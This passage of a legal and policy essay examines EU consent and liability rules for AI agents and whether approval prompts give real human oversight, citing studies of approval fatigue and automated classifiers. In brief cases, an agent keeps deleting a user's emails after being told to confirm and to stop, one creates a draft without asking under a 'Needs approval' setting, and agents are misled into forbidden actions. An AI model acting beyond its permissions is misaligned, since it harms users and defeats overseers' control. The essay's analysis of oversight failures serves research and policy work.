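A separate prompt could obtain the applicant's explicit consent. It might name the lender, explain that its software will decide using the applicant's bank statements and that nobody will review the decision first, and offer the choices "I agree" and "I want a person to decide". Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent, a screen with yes and no boxes can be used to obtain explicit consent, provided that the text clearly states what the person is agreeing to. The second choice would help make the consent freely given,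 as long as the lender honoured it.

Standing permissions are much weaker as consent. Many people will tell an agent to stop asking and to approve every form it needs to submit. But that instruction, given on Monday, cannot be specific and informed consent to an automated decision by a lender the agent first finds on Thursday.

Sometimes the agent ticks the lender's consent box itself. If the user didn't know about the box, they have made no statement of consent. The case is harder if the user wrote, "Apply to this lender, and agree to its automated decision." People can authorise others to deliver declarations for them, and the agent might be only a messenger, like a browser that transmits a click. No authority appears to have decided whether a user can give a controller explicit consent this way. If they can, the instruction should have to meet every condition that a direct click would.

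The lender must also be able to prove the consent, even if the prompt appeared in another company's app. It may receive only a message from the agent that the user agrees. It would need a reliable record of the wording the user saw and of the user's own answer, which it could require from the agent's company by contract. Alternatively, the lender could send the user its own consent page and refuse answers from agents.

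A user who clicks "I agree" on the well-worded prompt without reading it may still have validly consented, because the law mainly examines what the controller explained and whether the person clearly agreed, and does not require proof that they read the text. A recruiter who approves a decision without reading it, by contrast, has not reviewed anything. The Board has warned that too many consent requests cause "click fatigue", and it expects controllers to deal with the problem. A lender that places its request among 60 routine prompts could therefore find it difficult to defend the consent it obtains.

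## What would make approval of an agent's action more than nominal

Most published figures on approval prompts come from coding agents, which write software and ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands.

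### Why a 97% approval rate does not prove inattention

An approval rate, like an override rate, means little without a count of the requests that should have been refused. If 10 of 1,000 commands were dangerous, a reviewer who refused all ten would still approve 99%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but infers that many users click by reflex, partly because the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, since people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

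By their own account, developers seem to review risky requests more carefully than routine ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, but 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A developer who quickly approves 95 requests to read files and studies the other five could approve nearly everything without being careless. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher.

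Planting a bad request gives better evidence than asking people about their habits. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

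Two smaller experiments used everyday tasks such as email, travel and purchasing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The table covers the participants who saw an ordinary prompt for every action.

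| Experiment | Participants | Bad requests | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 40% |

Participants refused more bad requests where bad requests were common, but the requests also differed in kind. In Yan's study, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, but only seven let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. Real working sessions probably resemble Anthropic's test, because dangerous requests are rare in both. However, Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and the company was promoting an automated alternative to prompts.

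None of the three experiments tested a decision about a person, such as a loan refusal. But an office agent can use the same kind of prompt to ask whether it may send a refusal letter.

### Showing the consequence and the evidence

Suppose the bank's agent assembles a customer's file, drafts a refusal and asks an employee for permission to send it. The Article 29 Working Party's criteria for meaningful review are authority, competence, the relevant data and influence on the result. These criteria predate such prompts, but one can check them fairly directly on a screen.

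An employee can better judge an agent's action when the approval prompt describes its effect. "Refuse this customer's application for €9,000 because of low income?" makes the stakes clear, while "Send letter_0412.pdf?" only names a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and computer files, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command without its effect. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

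Even an exact description of the action is sometimes not enough. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history reveals that sending it would break the user's rule.

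Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people progressively more help with such cases.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with one statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

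Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts at all. The final drop in bad approvals, from 39 to 29 out of 120, could be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Stating the consequence made no difference where the violation depended on several linked steps.

For the bank, the facts include the payslips and bank statements. If the agent has treated a monthly income as an annual one, its summary will repeat the mistake, and an employee who reads only that summary cannot find it. In the Salerno survey, 63% of respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

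Hossain and colleagues therefore take their facts from a separate record of what the agent did, and link each claim to an entry the reviewer can open. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the over-reliance their design is meant to prevent, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice such an error. The approval prompt must also match what the agent then does. If the agent edits the letter after the employee approves it, nobody has approved the letter the customer receives, so the software should ask for approval again.

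### Asking at the right moment and allowing a different result

Approval has to come before an action takes effect, and with an agent that moment is easy to miss. If the agent marks an application as refused in the bank's records and then asks to send the refusal letter, the employee is only deciding whether to tell the customer.

An agent may act without asking even when it has been told to ask first. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The software around the agent therefore has to hold back the action until someone answers.

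Even a setting that appears to require a person's approval may not do so. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking them, apparently because an automated reviewer had inferred their permission from the original request. A company relying on such a setting could believe its employees had approved actions that nobody saw.

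"Always allow" has the opposite fault, because the employee gives permission before seeing the application. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. Such permissions can also be hard to revoke. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to withdraw folder access once they had granted it in a session.

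The Working Party wanted a reviewer who could change the decision, and a prompt that offers only "allow" and "deny" does not permit that. An employee who clicks "deny" stops the refusal letter, but the customer still has no loan, and the application stalls or the agent drafts another refusal. The screen should also let the employee approve the loan, offer a smaller one or ask for a missing document.

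Salerno and colleagues add that tools should distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. An employee who finds that the agent has been counting customers' postcodes against them needs a way to stop it from doing so in every file.

### Enough time, and a person entitled to refuse

Better prompts take longer to read. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, which used short invented scenarios, participants took roughly twice as long per decision with the most helpful prompt as with the simplest one, and found the work more demanding. If a real loan file takes ten minutes, one employee can review at most 48 in an eight-hour day, while an agent could draft thousands of refusals. The bank therefore has to limit how many proposals reach each employee. Disabling the "allow" button for 30 seconds would not be enough, because people can wait without reading.

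Bulk approval removes even that limit, as when the recruiter approved 380 rejections in four minutes. Approving 200 appointment reminders together is harmless, but every loan refusal needs its own review.

Agents also put more time pressure on reviewers than a stack of files does, because work may stop until someone answers. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. The bank could relieve some of this pressure by letting the agent work on other files while a refusal waits for review.

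The approval prompt often goes to whoever is running the agent. That is the right person when a programmer is working on their own files. In the bank, it may be an assistant who started the batch but has no authority to decide on loans, so the software should send the proposed refusal to a loan officer.

### Fewer prompts or automated checks

One remedy for fatigue is to ask for approval only before serious or irreversible actions. The survey and the falling detection rate in Anthropic's test both support this. Most developers in the survey said they already examined risky requests more closely. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets automated checks handle his own coding but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

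Yan's experiment gives a reason for caution about rules set in advance. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data), 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions.

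That two-thirds partly reflects who received the prompts, because people who had chosen "never" for a category were not asked. The fall from 60% to 40% covers every overreaching action, so the difference in who was asked cannot explain it. But Yan added some participants to the rules group after the random assignment, and the rules covered broad categories that included many harmless actions. The experiment shows that fewer prompts do not automatically make people more careful, but it did not test a system that asks only about the few most serious actions.

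Whether the bank can claim human involvement depends on which of the agent's actions require approval. A security engineer may reserve approval for actions that destroy data or cannot be undone. The agent would then need approval to delete a folder but not to mark a customer "refused" in a database, although only the second is a decision about a person. If the bank instead chooses which actions need approval by their effect on people, it can claim human involvement in the refusals that a loan officer reviews. Letting the agent open files without approval does not weaken this claim, because approvals for opening files never supported it.

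The other remedy is to replace the person with an automated check. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for new coding sessions on several of its paid plans, and in October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. A program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky.

The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it had missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

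Hossain and colleagues tested a similar check on two agents that attackers tried to mislead. Without the check, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. With it, they did so in six and seven. The check had little effect on legitimate work, with each agent completing four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

Much of the benefit disappears if the check refers doubtful actions to a person who then clicks "allow". For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time.

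An accurate classifier can make an agent safer, but its checks do not count as human involvement. If only a classifier checks a bank's letter refusing a loan, the refusal is solely automated, and the bank needs an exception and safeguards under Article 22. If the classifier refers one refusal in 20 to a loan officer, only the referred refusals can count as human decisions. Anthropic's classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, which are different kinds of mistakes from wrongly refusing a creditworthy customer.

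Under the AI Act, a provider could count an automated check among the measures it builds into a high-risk system, but Article 14 would still require that people be able to understand, override and stop the system. The bank would probably do best to let software check the agent's technical actions and have employees spend their time on refusals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

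### Who answers for a careless click

If the employee approves a refusal without reading it, the duties under both laws still fall on the bank and the software company. Neither law makes the employee liable for the approval, but national law still determines whether an employer can discipline its staff or recover money from them.

The bank cannot avoid liability just by blaming the employee. In Case C-741/21, a company kept sending advertising to a customer who had objected, and argued that a member of staff had not followed instructions. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that this is not enough to free a controller from paying compensation under the GDPR.

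The legal position is less clear when consumers approve an agent's actions on their own behalf. Suppose an agent deletes a user's family photos or buys the wrong train ticket, and the company that sells the agent says the user approved the action.

By analogy, this defence should arguably carry less weight than companies might hope. Under both laws, a click counts for little if the person lacked the information, power or time to decide, and the organisation that arranged the process is responsible for those conditions. An agent's supplier designs the approval prompt and may know from its own data that users approve nearly everything. It would be odd to disregard an uninformed click when a bank relies on it against a customer but treat it as decisive when a software company relies on it against a user.

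The objection is that the GDPR and the AI Act protect people affected by decisions and do not allocate losses between a user and a supplier. A refused applicant had no control over the reviewer's carelessness, whereas the traveller could have read the date on the screen. Contract law often holds people to documents they signed without reading. Also, an agent that books travel is not normally high-risk under the AI Act.

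The legislative history supports the objection, because EU lawmakers treated liability as a separate subject. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

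The objection is right that neither law transfers the loss. But a national court may have to decide whether the supplier was careless or what the user agreed to, and it could sensibly use the criteria for meaningful review to ask what the prompt enabled the user to know. If the prompt clearly displayed "Lyon, 14 March, €64", a user who wanted to travel on the 15th has a weak complaint. If it displayed only "Run checkout script?", the click is little evidence of which ticket the user wanted.

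Some companies are trying to settle the matter in advance. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents from its customers' accounts. The bank also warned customers that they would have to bear any losses from giving an agent their login details, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

### How the new Product Liability Directive treats the user's fault

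The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. It expressly includes software, and a company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date from "after 9 December", which would have left products from 9 December itself uncovered, because the old directive covers only products from before that day. An agent already on sale could come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it.

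Member states must adopt national legislation by 9 December. Germany's new law applies from that day (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not put its bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so people there may have to wait for the new protection.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes professional data and property used exclusively for professional purposes. It therefore covers the deleted family photos but not the wrong train ticket, which is a purely financial loss. The customer whose loan application the bank refuses has no claim under the directive either, but keeps any claim under the GDPR.

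An injured user must first show that the agent was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Under the directive's preamble, in a text published by the Council of the EU, warnings alone do not make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes behaviour resulting from "a lack of concentration". Clicking through the fiftieth prompt of the day seems a good example. A company would struggle to argue that its agent was safe merely because every deletion required a click.

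Under Article 13(2) of the directive, a court may reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. The directive does not define fault or mention approval prompts, so national courts will have to decide when a user's careless approval counts as fault.

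The same inattention could therefore help prove the defect and reduce the compensation. A court should be slow to reduce compensation when the company relied on users being more attentive than it knew they were. It would have a better reason to do so if the prompt had said "Permanently delete 4,000 family photos?" and the user had approved it unread. If recovering the photos cost €2,000 and the court considered the user a quarter responsible, the company would pay €1,500.

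How much the manufacturer owes also depends on who approved the action. Under Article 13(1), a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If one flatmate approves the deletion and the agent destroys another flatmate's photos because of a defect, the company owes the second flatmate full compensation, although national law may let it recover part of that from the first. If the injured flatmate had approved the deletion, the court could have reduced the award.

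Under Article 15, a clause in the company's terms and conditions that makes users responsible for every action they approve cannot exclude or limit a claim under the directive. The clause may still matter for the train ticket, where contract and consumer law decide who pays.

Proof could be difficult for users, who rarely have a record of what the prompt displayed. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of damage. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, an injured patient might use this rule against the maker of an AI-controlled insulin pump if doctors had no effective way to override a dose. The failure to design for human oversight could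 then help establish liability without the analogy.
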